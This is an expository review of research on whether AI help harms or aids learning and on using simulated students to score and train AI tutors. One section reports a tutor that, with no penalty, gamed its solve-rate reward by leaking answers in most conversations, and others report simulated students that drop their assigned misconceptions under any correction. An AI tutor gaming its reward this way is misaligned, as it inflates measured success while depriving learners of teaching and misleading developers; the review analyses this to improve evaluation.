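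People with the button played better during training. When the researchers tested them without AI, they had improved by 30%, compared with 64% for people who got only the automatic tips, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. People with the button pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said using the button made training less rewarding. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap persisted in tests some weeks after the training ended.

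The players knew they were relying on the button too much. One told the interviewers that it wouldn't help them win games against people later on. More skilled players overused it just as beginners did, but those who had spent more time on chess before the study lost less by doing so.

Both groups had an AI, so the trial cannot show whether either learned more or less than it would have without one. It isolates the effect of letting learners choose when to get help. The researchers attribute the losses to requests for help on positions that were difficult but solvable for the player. This evidence is correlational, because players decided when to press the button.

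### When practising with AI taught more

In the cover-letter experiments in *Coach not crutch*, by contrast, people who had practised with an AI tool wrote better letters on unassisted tests, both straight afterwards and a day later. In another of the paper's experiments, with 2,003 people, some participants did not practise and only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten. On the unassisted test they did as well as those who had practised with the tool, and 0.37 standard deviations better than those who had practised alone. People who used the tool therefore seem to have learned mainly from seeing a good example.

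The researchers also compared the tool with professional editors, who had 25 years of experience on average and sent each writer comments and a rewritten letter. In this experiment, with 2,997 people, a language model later scored those who had revised with AI 0.20 standard deviations higher than those who had an editor's help. Human readers who had to pick which applicant to interview showed no preference between the two groups.

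AI helped people learn to write cover letters but not to solve equations. The researchers think this is because a reader can see what makes a letter good, such as short sentences and bold headings, and copy it, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem does not reveal the steps that led to it.

Another difference that may matter as much is that practising cover letters without AI taught people almost nothing. A day later, they were only 0.05 standard deviations ahead of people who had not practised, which is no detectable difference. An AI tool does no harm by replacing practice that teaches nothing, but practising fractions or debugging probably does teach people something, so learners have more to lose when AI replaces it.

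The incentives were different too. The letter writers could take as long as they liked and knew they would then take a paid test without AI. The Turkish students earned marks for their practice answers, which gave them a reason to get the answers however they could. But warning people about a test is not enough by itself, because the Turkish students and the developers also knew one would follow.

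The scoring may also have favoured the AI group. The tool revised letters according to five principles of clear writing, and the language model then scored the test letters on the same five. Everyone had a lesson on the principles beforehand, so the test was fair, but people could score well by picking up exactly what the tool did. That would fit the smaller differences human readers saw.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports another exception besides cover letters. In the experiment, 211 US undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it under supervision. The researchers randomly chose which students could use ordinary chatbots. On a short test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been given access scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard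 deviations) higher than the others, and a week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. More of them broke the rules on the first test, but the researchers calculate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

Access to AI did not change how long these students worked, but they spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. The test was about the topic, so the AI took over writing that the test did not measure and left more time for relevant reading. In the Turkish classrooms, the AI could do the same work that the exam tested. The effect of AI on learning may therefore depend on whether it does the work being tested. This is still a hypothesis because it compares separate trials with different students and tasks, but it explains more of the results than a general claim that AI helps or harms learning.

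### How people use the AI

An average can hide gains for some people and losses for others. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues. Senior lawyers who had worked with AI outperformed the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers who had worked with AI showed no average gain, but they were more likely than juniors in the control group to score either poorly or well.

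Many researchers have therefore looked at how people use the AI. Their findings agree closely, but nearly all are correlations, because people chose how to use the tool.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers who had AI and sorted their use of it into six patterns. Average quiz scores were below 40% for the patterns in which developers had the assistant write or debug most of their code (12 people). The averages were 65% or more for the patterns in which they asked for explanations or put only conceptual questions to it (another 12 people), about the same as for the developers who had no AI. Some patterns contain only two or three people, and Anthropic notes that the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores.

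Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows why that caution is necessary. They asked people with GPT-5 how they had used it:

| Reported use of GPT-5 | Share of AI group | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Control group (no access) | | 77% |

People who asked GPT-5 for answers scored 11 points lower than people who asked for hints, but some or all of that gap could reflect differences in ability or diligence that existed beforehand. The people who never used GPT-5 did much the same practice as the control group, yet they scored 12 points higher. The AI cannot have caused that difference, so they must have been more able or more diligent to begin with, even though the groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, which consisted of three easy problems.

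In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) randomly varied how many points people gave up for help, to get better evidence of causation. In their experiment, 124 people solved logic puzzles in which they put six objects in order using a set of clues. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes in one of three conditions, then alone again. In two conditions, they could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI, which was always right, show them where one object belonged. In the third, they had no help.

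From the first phase to the last, people with no access to help sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. This is the order we would expect if easy help weakens learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical threshold, accuracy in the last phase did not differ between conditions, and 33 of the 82 people who could buy help never did.

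The stronger result from the puzzles is a correlation between working alone first and improvement. People who spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle working alone before they asked for help improved more. After Wu and colleagues controlled for this share and initial ability, the number of requests no longer predicted improvement. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which reports an earlier puzzle experiment by the same group, found that heavy users of AI did worse than comparable people and that light users did about as well as people who used none.

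What people type to an AI may also help predict how well they do later without it. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had 139 people play the end of a Connect Four game and 111 play the end of an Othello game, with a chat assistant that would reveal the best next move on request. The players then faced similar positions alone. Those who had explained their own thinking to the assistant tended to do better (a correlation of 0.36), and those who had simply asked for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). Players also tended to do better if the assistant had explained the position to them, and worse if it had told them the next move.

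These correlations are modest, and prior understanding could also explain them, since a player who already half understands a position has some thinking to explain. The researchers left out people who called themselves skilled players, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. To find out whether thinking aloud helps, they would have to assign some players at random to explain their reasoning before the assistant replied.

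Yao's own study has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and looked for signs of AI use in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Users who showed more of these signs after ChatGPT's release improved more slowly, but the relation was not significant among users who had also reached contests that ban AI. Yao could not observe AI use directly, and strong programmers also solve problems at the first attempt.

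### Three explanations for a lower score

Even in a properly randomised experiment, people can score low just after the AI is removed for different reasons. They may have learned less because they missed the practice that builds the skill. Or they may have learned just as much, but give up early because they are used to instant answers, or need a few minutes to adjust to losing the tool in the middle of a task.

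Liu and colleagues tried to rule out the disruption of losing a tool as an explanation for their results. In their second and third experiments, the control group also had a sidebar, with either worked solutions they had already seen or general advice about taking tests, and it disappeared when the AI did. This controls for the change on the screen but not fully for the loss of the tool, because people don't depend on a list of tips as they might on a program that solves every problem.

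Their figures show that giving up explains only part of the AI group's lower scores. In the first experiment, the AI group attempted 80% of the test problems and solved 57%, so they got about 71% of their attempts right, compared with about 83% for the control group. In the second experiment, the figures were about 79% and 83%. If the AI group had merely skipped more problems, they should have matched the control group on the problems they attempted, unless lower motivation also made them careless.

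The Turkish trial offers better evidence against the idea that the jolt of losing the AI lowers scores. The hint-giving tutor had helped its users far more than the plain chatbot helped theirs, but after losing it they still did as well on the exam as the control group, who also had to put away their books. So taking a chatbot away does not necessarily lower scores, although the hint group may have learned more than the control group and the jolt may have cancelled the gain.

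Evidence from the workplace supports this. Yao reports that the call-centre staff studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues still handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they first used it. Momentary disorientation also can't easily explain the chess players' deficit, which lasted for weeks. In a study of 26,000 students described by The Decoder, a news site about AI, homework scores had risen by 18% six months after students first used AI, while their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The study was not randomised, so these estimates are valid only if students who took up AI would otherwise have developed like those who had not yet done so.

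An extra group would separate lost practice from the other two explanations. Its members would practise alone, use an AI on an unrelated task, lose it without warning, and then take the test, so they would have all the practice and all the disruption. The group that practised alone would do the same unrelated task without AI, so that both groups were equally tired. To tell low persistence from the jolt of losing the AI, the researchers could also pay half of each group for every correct test answer.

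| If the cause is | The extra group should score like | Paying for correct answers should |
|---|---|---|
| Lost practice | People who practised alone | Leave the gap as it was |
| Lower persistence | People who practised with AI | Shrink the gap |
| The jolt of losing the tool | People who practised with AI | Leave most of the gap |

A jolt should also fade after a few unassisted warm-up problems, or by the time of a delayed test, while missing skill should not.

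A group that doesn't practise, like the one in the cover-letter trial, is easier to add and nearly as useful. Losing practice to an AI can, at worst, leave people where they would have been without any. If people who practised with AI score below people who never practised, something other than lost practice must be lowering their scores.

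## How simulated learners are built and used to score a tutor

A real person who has learned fractions from one tutor can't forget them and start again with another. A developer can reset a simulated learner after each conversation, and so can test ten tutors, or one tutor ten times, on the same learner in the same state. Adak and colleagues found simulated learners in 14 of the 88 papers they coded. Some of those papers used them to test a tutor and some to train one.

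To score a tutor this way, a developer goes through four steps:

1. Specify a learner, which means choosing a program to play the student and deciding what it knows at the start.
2. Give it a problem to solve alone.
3. Let it converse with the tutor about the problem.
4. Give it the problem again, and report the change as the tutor's effect.

Steps 2 and 4 estimate K₀ and K₁ for the simulated learner. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so developers usually collect several answers and calculate the solve rate, the share that are correct. If a simulated student gets 2 of 8 answers right before the conversation and 6 of 8 right after it, its solve rate rises from 25% to 75%, and the tutor scores 50 points.

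Simulated conversations cost very little. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor on about 2,000 mathematics problems, with eight conversations for each. They put the computing cost at about $400, or two to three cents per conversation. Testing on a simulated learner also spares real students from a bad version of the tutor.

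The idea of testing tutors on simulated learners is older than language models. According to *TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025), John Self, who founded the learned society for AI in education, wanted "executable student models" to serve as "wind tunnels" for tutoring systems. Such tests are useful to the extent that the simulated learner behaves like a student, which depends on how its developers build it.

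### What the learner knows and what a lesson changes

Most language models used to simulate students can already do much of school mathematics. The developer has to restrict that ability and decide what a lesson will change in the simulated student.

| Type of learner | What holds its knowledge down | What changes when it is taught |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | An instruction to act like a student, or the limits of a weak model | The conversation it can refer to |
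| Persona | A description of one student, sometimes with a list of gaps | The conversation, sometimes with a record of skills |
| Example dialogues | Samples of how students talk and go wrong | The conversation |
| Fine-tuning on real student turns | Training that makes student-like replies more likely | The conversation |
| Preference training | Training that favours the more realistic of two replies | The conversation |
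| Unlearning | Training that damages its knowledge of chosen topics | The model itself, through further training |
| Cognitive model | It starts without the skill | Its stored skills |

For the first five types, the same unchanged model takes both tests. The only difference is that it can refer to the conversation during the second test, like a student with a transcript of the lesson on the desk.

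The simplest way to simulate a learner is to prompt a language model to act like one. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues told their student model to "act as much like a student as possible" and said that it might or might not know how to solve the problem. This prompt does little to limit the model's knowledge, but the model still needed help because it was small (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) and the researchers kept only problems that it solved between 1% and 60% of the time. The method does not work for easier material or stronger models, because the model can already solve the problems and has to pretend that it can't.

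A persona describes a particular student for the model to play. In *ConvoLearn* (2026), the student is Jamie, a seventh-grader who "genuinely doesn't understand" a concept in Earth science, replies in a sentence or two and sometimes misunderstands. The prompt in *DeepTutor* (2026) also lists things the student has never encountered and forbids the model to show any knowledge of them. In *Who Am I?* (2026), Duan and colleagues base the persona on a real student's earlier answers and tutoring conversations.

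*PEARL* (2026) describes a more elaborate simulator. It splits a problem into units of knowledge, records how well the simulated student has mastered each one, and updates that record during the conversation. A lesson can therefore change the recorded mastery, but it doesn't change the underlying knowledge of the language model that writes the student's replies.

Developers can also put example dialogues in the prompt for the model to imitate. If they have enough real conversations, they can instead fine-tune the model, training it further so that it tends to respond as the students did. In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) fine-tuned a student model on conversations from Polygence, a company with more than 100,000 hours of recorded one-to-one tutoring. They then had ten simulated students talk to each tutor ten times. They scored the quality of the conversations, including how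 much the student talked and how much the tutor found out about the student's background, but did not measure learning.

Preference training usually follows fine-tuning. The developer trains the model on pairs of possible replies to favour the better one in each pair. *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* (2026) formed its pairs from different continuations of the same programming student's work.

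*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 382 online conversations between human tutors and middle-school students. Each simulator received a real conversation up to some point and had to produce the student's next message. The prompted simulators in the table ran on GPT-4.1, and the trained ones ran on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

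| Method | Same kind of message as the real student | Same error, when the real student made one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 50% | 2% |
| Persona (five personality traits) | 53% | 3% |
| Example dialogue | 51% | 3% |
| Summary of the student's behaviour in this conversation | 51% | 19% |
| Fine-tuning | 67% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | 68% | 5% |

Training on real students clearly helped the models choose the right kind of message, such as an answer or a question. But none of the methods was good at reproducing a student's mistakes, even when the prompt included a summary describing them. Nobody could score 100% on this test, since the same student might have replied differently on another day. The persona and the example dialogue also gave simulators an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose them using the conversation the simulator had to predict.

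Preference training added little to fine-tuning. Scarlatos and colleagues made the preference pairs by having the fine-tuned model write several candidate replies and scoring each on how similar it was to the student's real reply. They suspect that too few candidates contained the student's actual error for the model to learn from them.

### Learners that change when taught

A lesson can also change the simulated learner itself. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, first damaged a small model's knowledge of the programming language Python by training it towards plausible wrong answers. The original model answered about 85% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and the most heavily damaged versions answered fewer than half correctly. A stronger model then coached the damaged one, which they trained further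 on the coach's explanations. It regained some but not all of its lost accuracy. Recovering suppressed knowledge may be much easier than learning something for the first time, so the speed of recovery is a poor guide to how fast a beginner would learn.

Older simulated learners, such as SimStudent and the Apprentice Learner, avoid this problem by starting without the skill. They are cognitive models, programs that implement a theory of how people learn. They learn a procedure, such as adding fractions, from a few worked examples and corrections.

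The TutorGym testbed connects learners of this kind to lessons on 223 topics from existing tutoring systems. At each step, the learner receives a description of the screen and proposes an action, such as typing 7 in a particular box. The tutoring system marks the action +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the learner updates its skills. When the learner has no action to propose, the system demonstrates the correct step, which the learner treats as a worked example.

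Weitekamp and colleagues cite studies in which cognitive models of this kind predicted the results of experiments, or reproduced students' learning curves (the fall in errors with practice) without being fitted to the students' data. But these programs learn from boxes, buttons and marked steps. Song and colleagues note that the programs typically depend on hand-built models of the subject and can't hold an open-ended conversation, so they are of little use for testing a chatbot that teaches by explaining.

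TutorGym can also use language models as students. Weitekamp and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku through 30 topics, adding each attempt and its mark to the prompt. The models' learning curves looked much like those of 192 human learners. But the researchers doubt that the models learned any mathematics, since nothing in them had permanently changed. They think the earlier attempts mainly showed the models where to enter answers and in what order, so a model's learning curve can resemble a person's even if the model hasn't learned the subject.

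### A reward for solving and a penalty for bad teaching

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used the solve rate to train a tutor as well as to score it. Their method was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The tutor was Qwen2.5 7B, another small model. Sometimes the student opened with an attempt at the problem and sometimes the tutor spoke first, and they could exchange up to 16 messages. The researchers then calculated two numbers:

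- **r_sol**, the solve rate after the conversation. The student model wrote eight solutions with the conversation in view, and r_sol was the share with the right answer.
- **r_ped**, a pedagogical quality score of either 1 or 0. A third language model judged whether the tutor had given away too much of the solution, and whether its messages were brief and natural and left most of the talking to the student. It judged each question twice, and a single rejection made the score 0.

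The reward for the whole conversation was

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the researchers choose. If the judge accepts the teaching, the second term is zero and the reward equals the solve rate. If the judge rejects it, the tutor loses λ. The formula leaves out the solve rate before the conversation because training compares eight conversations about the same problem with the same student, which all start from the same level.

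The researchers trained separate tutors with different values of λ, tested them on 500 new problems, and reported the change in solve rate from before to after the conversation. A model from a different family judged how often each tutor leaked the solution. The last column shows ratings from another model, built to rate teaching.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution | Teaching rating |
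|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash (Google's tutoring model) | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to raise the solve rate by telling the student the answer. LearnLM had the best teaching rating and almost never leaked a solution, but its student improved least. A developer who looked at only one of these measures could pick the tutor that does worst on another.

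A simplified calculation shows how the choice of λ settles which tutor wins. Suppose that the judge rejects every conversation with a leaked solution and accepts all the others. A tutor's average score is then its gain minus λ times its leak rate. (Using the gain instead of the final solve rate lowers every tutor's score by the same amount, so the order stays the same.) These are the scores, in points, for the tutors trained with λ = 0 and λ = 1.5:

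| Penalty used for scoring | Tutor that leaks 89.5% of the time | Tutor that leaks 5.4% of the time | Preferred tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 21.2 | The one that leaks |
| 0.1 | 27.3 | 20.7 | The one that leaks |
| 0.5 | −8.6 | 18.5 | The one that rarely leaks |
| 1 | −53.3 | 15.8 | The one that rarely leaks |

The preference switches at a penalty of about 0.18. The simulation can't show which penalty would help real students most, so the developer has to decide how heavily to penalize giving away an answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one student model and did not validate the results with real students. They also note that a delayed test of transfer would measure learning more accurately.

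A high teaching score doesn't guarantee that the student reaches the right answer either. In one of the paper's problems, someone means to square a number but presses the square-root key by mistake and gets 9. The number was therefore 81, and the correct result is 81², or 6,561. In the paper's example of good teaching, the tutor trained with λ = 0.75 asks guiding questions, leads the student to answer 81, and congratulates the student. In its example of bad teaching on the same problem, another model, DeepSeek V3, does all the work itself and gets 6,561.

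Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used a similar reward without simulating a full conversation. A student model estimated the probability that the student's next reply would be correct, and GPT-4o rated the tutor's message for teaching quality. The reward was a weighted average of the two. The predicted chance of a correct reply was 65% after the trained tutor's messages and 49% after GPT-4o's, while their teaching ratings were nearly the same.

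The same student model supplied both the training signal and the final 65%, so the result shows that the tutor improved as measured by that model. The dialogues came from a collection in which GPT-3.5 had simulated the students. The researchers call the lack of real students the most significant limitation of their work.

### Simulators trained on individual students

A tutor that adapts to each student needs simulated students who differ from one another in realistic ways. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) simulates 60 real people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. One person's records are too few to train a model, so the researchers trained the simulators in two stages. For chess, they first trained a small language model on 100,000 records from 100 players to teach it the mistakes players share. They then made a copy for each of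 the 30 players and trained it on 1,000 of that player's records.

The simulators were scored on two measures, fidelity and guidance responsiveness. Fidelity is how well the simulator reproduces what a particular student did. In chess, it is the share of new positions in which the simulator picks the move the player made. Guidance responsiveness is how often the simulator corrects a mistake after receiving a tutor's advice.

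| Chess simulator | Fidelity | Guidance responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted with the player's history | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Maia2 is a program that predicts the moves of human chess players at a given skill level. It can't use written advice, so its score of 0.27 is only how often it would have found the right move anyway. GPT-5.4 could follow advice but was poor at imitating individual players. StudentSim also beat GPT-5.4 on both measures in English and mathematics, though its lead on fidelity was much smaller than in chess (0.56 against 0.51 in English, and 0.64 against 0.61 in mathematics).

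Unlike the fidelity scores, the responsiveness scores don't compare the simulator with real behaviour. To score well, the simulator must always give the correct answer after advice, whatever the real student would have done. In chess and mathematics, the real students never received the advice, because a language model wrote it afterwards to lead towards a known solution. A simulator that perfectly copied a player who ignores good advice would therefore get a low score. A tutor's developer most needs to know the simulator's response fidelity, meaning how closely its changes after teaching match a real learner's, but guidance responsiveness doesn't measure this.

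Yang and colleagues then used the chess simulator to train a tutor. The tutor received a player's real mistake and wrote advice, and the simulator chose a new move. The reward depended on how much better the new move was, according to the chess engine Stockfish. Eight competitive players rated the advice without knowing which tutor had written it.

| Chess tutor | Advice with no misleading error | Guidance (1 to 5) | Personalisation (1 to 5) |
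|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor came first on all three ratings, but the better simulator may not be the main reason. The tutor's reward included two scores that the GPT-5.4 version's lacked, one for describing the board accurately and one for following the intended teaching style. The largest gains were in accuracy and personalisation, which are close to what those scores rewarded. On guidance, the StudentSim tutor led the GPT-5.4 version by only 0.23 points on a five-point scale.

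The researchers present the tutor as a proof of concept and leave the simulation of remembering and forgetting to future work. Their raters judged written advice, which is E2 evidence on Adak and colleagues' scale. Nobody tested whether training with the tutor made players better.

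## Why simulated learners can overstate learning

A simulated learner may answer more questions correctly after a conversation even if the tutor taught it nothing. An invented example shows how much of a tutor's score could come from causes other than teaching.

A maths problem asks for the original price of a coat that costs £40 after a 20% discount. The answer is £50, but many students add 20% to £40 and get £48. A developer instructs a language model to play a student who gets such problems wrong, and the model solves this one in 20% of attempts. A tutor then explains discounts to the model and mentions that the coat cost £50. Afterwards the model solves the problem in 80% of attempts, so the tutor's score is a gain of 60 percentage points.

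Three checks can help separate the possible causes of this rise. First, the developer can run a tutor-free control by replacing everything the tutor wrote with neutral messages such as "Have another look." Second, the developer can keep the tutoring but delete the answer from it. Third, the developer can set a new problem that needs the same method, such as finding the original price of a bicycle that costs £90 after 25% off.

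| What the model sees before the test | Coat problem | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Neutral messages | 45% | 45% |
| Tutoring without the answer | 60% | 50% |
| Full tutoring | 80% | 50% |

Neutral messages alone add 25 points, presumably because the model stops playing the learner. Seeing the answer adds another 20 (80 − 60). The remaining 15 points come from the tutor's explanations (60 − 45), but only 5 of them carry over to the new problem (50 − 45). Even those 5 points are measured with the conversation still in the model's context.

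This division is approximate because the causes can overlap. Reading the answer might also make the model stop acting. With 100 attempts per condition, a difference of 5 points could easily be chance, so the developer needs many problems as well as many attempts.

When a developer compares two tutors, the 25 free points cancel out only if the fault adds the same amount to both scores. Leaked answers don't, because they favour the tutor that leaks more. And if the free points bring the solve rate close to 100%, a better tutor can't score much higher than a worse one.

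The table lists six faults that can inflate a tutor's score. Adak and colleagues describe most of them and suggest checks, but they rely mostly on argument, so the last column summarizes what evidence there is for each fault.

| Fault | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model already has the knowledge it pretends to lack | Tutor-free control | Measured |
| The conversation or prompt gives away the answer | Remove the answer; set a new problem | Measured |
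| The student's profile gives away how to teach it | Change the profile but not the skills | Argued |
| The student always pays attention and cooperates | Compare with records of real students | Behaviour measured, effect on tutors' scores argued |
| The student forgets nothing between sessions | Compare delayed tests with real students' | Argued |
| One model family is student, reward and judge | Use other models and human judges | Argued for tutors, related effect measured in other AI agents |

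### Knowledge the model only pretends to lack

Yuan and colleagues use the term "competence paradox" for the problem of asking a broadly capable model to play someone who knows only part of a subject. A child who has never learned to borrow in subtraction can't do it, but a language model playing that child can, and has to keep avoiding it.

Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a valid simulated student. It should apply a given misconception consistently wherever it is relevant. Its mistakes should follow from the knowledge the developer specified for it, and stay stable across similar problems and throughout a conversation. On everything else, it should perform at its supposed level, without taking expert shortcuts or making random errors. Yuan and colleagues argue for these requirements but don't test any simulator against them. Other researchers have measured how far models fall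 short.

An instruction to act like an average student often fails to produce one. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 language models 489 multiple-choice questions from a US national assessment of students in grades 4, 8 and 12. They placed models and students on one scale with the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer is

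P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. The average student has θ = 0, which is the 50th percentile. A test-taker with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on a question with b = 0 and stands at about the 84th percentile. A good simulation of an average student should therefore score near the 50th percentile.

The models answered the questions normally and also under instructions to act as an average student in the grade. These are some of their percentiles among fourth-graders:

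| Model | Mathematics, normally | Mathematics, as average student | Reading, normally | Reading, as average student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 | 44.7 | 99.7 | 61.8 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 99.8 | 75.3 | 99.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6 | 18.5 | 98.2 | 5.2 |

OpenAI's o3-mini barely changed, while Qwen2.5 7B went from near the top to near the bottom. GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to the average in fourth-grade mathematics but at the 12th percentile in eighth-grade mathematics. No combination of model and prompt worked for every grade and both subjects, and models trained for teaching did no better than general ones. All of these models are old now, so the percentiles are weak evidence about current ones.

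A simulated student that performs too poorly before tutoring is more likely to make the tutor seem more effective than it is, because its score is artificially low and it can still solve the problems. One that performs too well leaves the tutor little room to raise its score.

Almost any correction can make a model stop playing a weak student. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested seven models with something close to a tutor-free control. Each model played a student who had given a wrong answer. For example, a student who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 63 for 182 − 125 instead of 57. The model then received one of three kinds of feedback: advice about the actual misconception, advice about a different misconception, or only a statement that the answer was wrong.

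Do and colleagues measured how often the simulated student switched to the right answer after each kind of feedback. Their Selective Flip Score is the rate after the right advice minus the average of the other two rates. It is 1 if the student always corrects itself after the right advice and never after the other two kinds, and 0 if the content of the feedback makes no difference. The table shows results for three of the models on arithmetic problems.

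| Model | Right advice | Advice about another mistake | "Wrong" only | Selective Flip Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

Five of the seven models corrected themselves at least 92% of the time when told only that they were wrong. With such a student, a tutor that diagnoses the mistake scores hardly better than one that just says "try again". One simulated student received advice about the wrong misconception, then explained its new answer by saying that absolute values can't be negative, which the feedback had not mentioned. Asking the models to explain their wrong answers first did not fix the problem. Several explained the misconception convincingly and then abandoned it at the first correction.

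The test has two weaknesses. The prompt contained the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had to work out which advice fitted. Do and colleagues also had no real students for comparison, and real students sometimes correct a careless mistake after hearing only that they are wrong. But a student who corrects the answer this way more than nine times in ten probably never had the misconception.

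Training can make models more selective about when they change an answer. After fine-tuning, one small model's score rose by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on a second set. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples to fit the researchers' rule about when a student should change an answer, so the higher scores do not show that the model responds as students do.

Longer conversations give a simulated learner more chances to depart from its assigned profile. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated primary-school pupils, all chosen because the pupil breached its profile at least once. In the two tasks on subtraction and science, more than half of the breaches were displays of too much knowledge. In a first-grade addition task, the share was 36.5%.

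Xu and colleagues then recreated moments when a simulated pupil had shown more knowledge than its profile allowed. GPT-5.3-chat, the model that had played the pupils, broke the profile again in 61.7% of the subtraction cases when they gave it only the teacher's question. When they included the earlier conversation, the rate was 70% to 90%, depending on how they presented it. The science task showed the same pattern at lower rates, as did most of the other models they tested. A developer who checks a simulator with single questions may therefore miss much of the problem. However, the cases all came from conversations in which a model had broken its profile, which could make these failures look more dependent on conversation than they are.

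The evidence on whether better models will solve this is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally broke the profile less often, though making a model reason for longer did not reliably help. *The Imperfect Learner* (2025) likewise reports that stronger models can suppress knowledge when told to, though models vary widely in how well they do it. Do and colleagues found the opposite, that models better at solving the problems were less selective. The prompts may explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues gave their simulated pupils detailed profiles of what they knew and got wrong, while Do and colleagues gave their simulated students only a wrong answer.

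### Matching real students' mistakes

The comparison of simulation methods by Scarlatos and colleagues shows how far simulated students are from real ones. The researchers compared each simulated message with the student's real one on seven measures, using conversations from Eedi, an online learning platform, each about a multiple-choice mathematics problem. They used 1,529 other conversations for training and validation. The ranges in the table cover four kinds of prompt and four fine-tuned versions. All the measures run from 0 to 1, but the table shows those that count matches as percentages.

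| Measure | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Prompt with a summary of the student's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of message | 50–58% | 66–68% | 51% |
| Right or wrong, as the student was | 59–60% | 56–58% | 68% |
| Same error, when the student made one | 1–3% | 5–8% | 19% |
| Similar change in estimated skills | 0.81–0.84 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.81 |
| Similar meaning | 0.55–0.60 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.60 |
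| Similar wording | 0.16–0.22 | 0.31–0.32 | 0.21 |
| How well the message leads to the tutor's real reply | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Prompted models gave mostly correct answers, and real students in these conversations were right more often than wrong, so the two often matched on correctness by default. The match rate therefore overstates how well the models simulate students. When such a model plays the student, a tutor's questions will seem to succeed more often than they would with real students.

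Fine-tuning improved most measures, but even the best fine-tuned version reproduced only 8% of students' errors. Three people with experience of teaching mathematics checked a sample and found similar rates, 4% for the plain prompt and 6% for a fine-tuned model. A tutor has to work out why a student went wrong, so a high score with simulated students who make different mistakes is weak evidence that it can help real ones. Real students also differed from one another more than their simulations. Some wrote at length or sounded helpless throughout, while each model wrote in much the same way whichever student it was simulating.

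Scarlatos and colleagues used data from one subject on one platform, and they compared single messages rather than what students could do after the conversation. They measured how simulated students differ from real ones but did not measure how many points that difference adds to a tutor's score.

### Leaked answers and leaked profiles

The answer can leak to the simulated student through the tutor's messages or through the student's own prompt, for example if the developer includes a worked solution to show what the model should avoid. A simulated student that merely copies the answer then counts as having learned.

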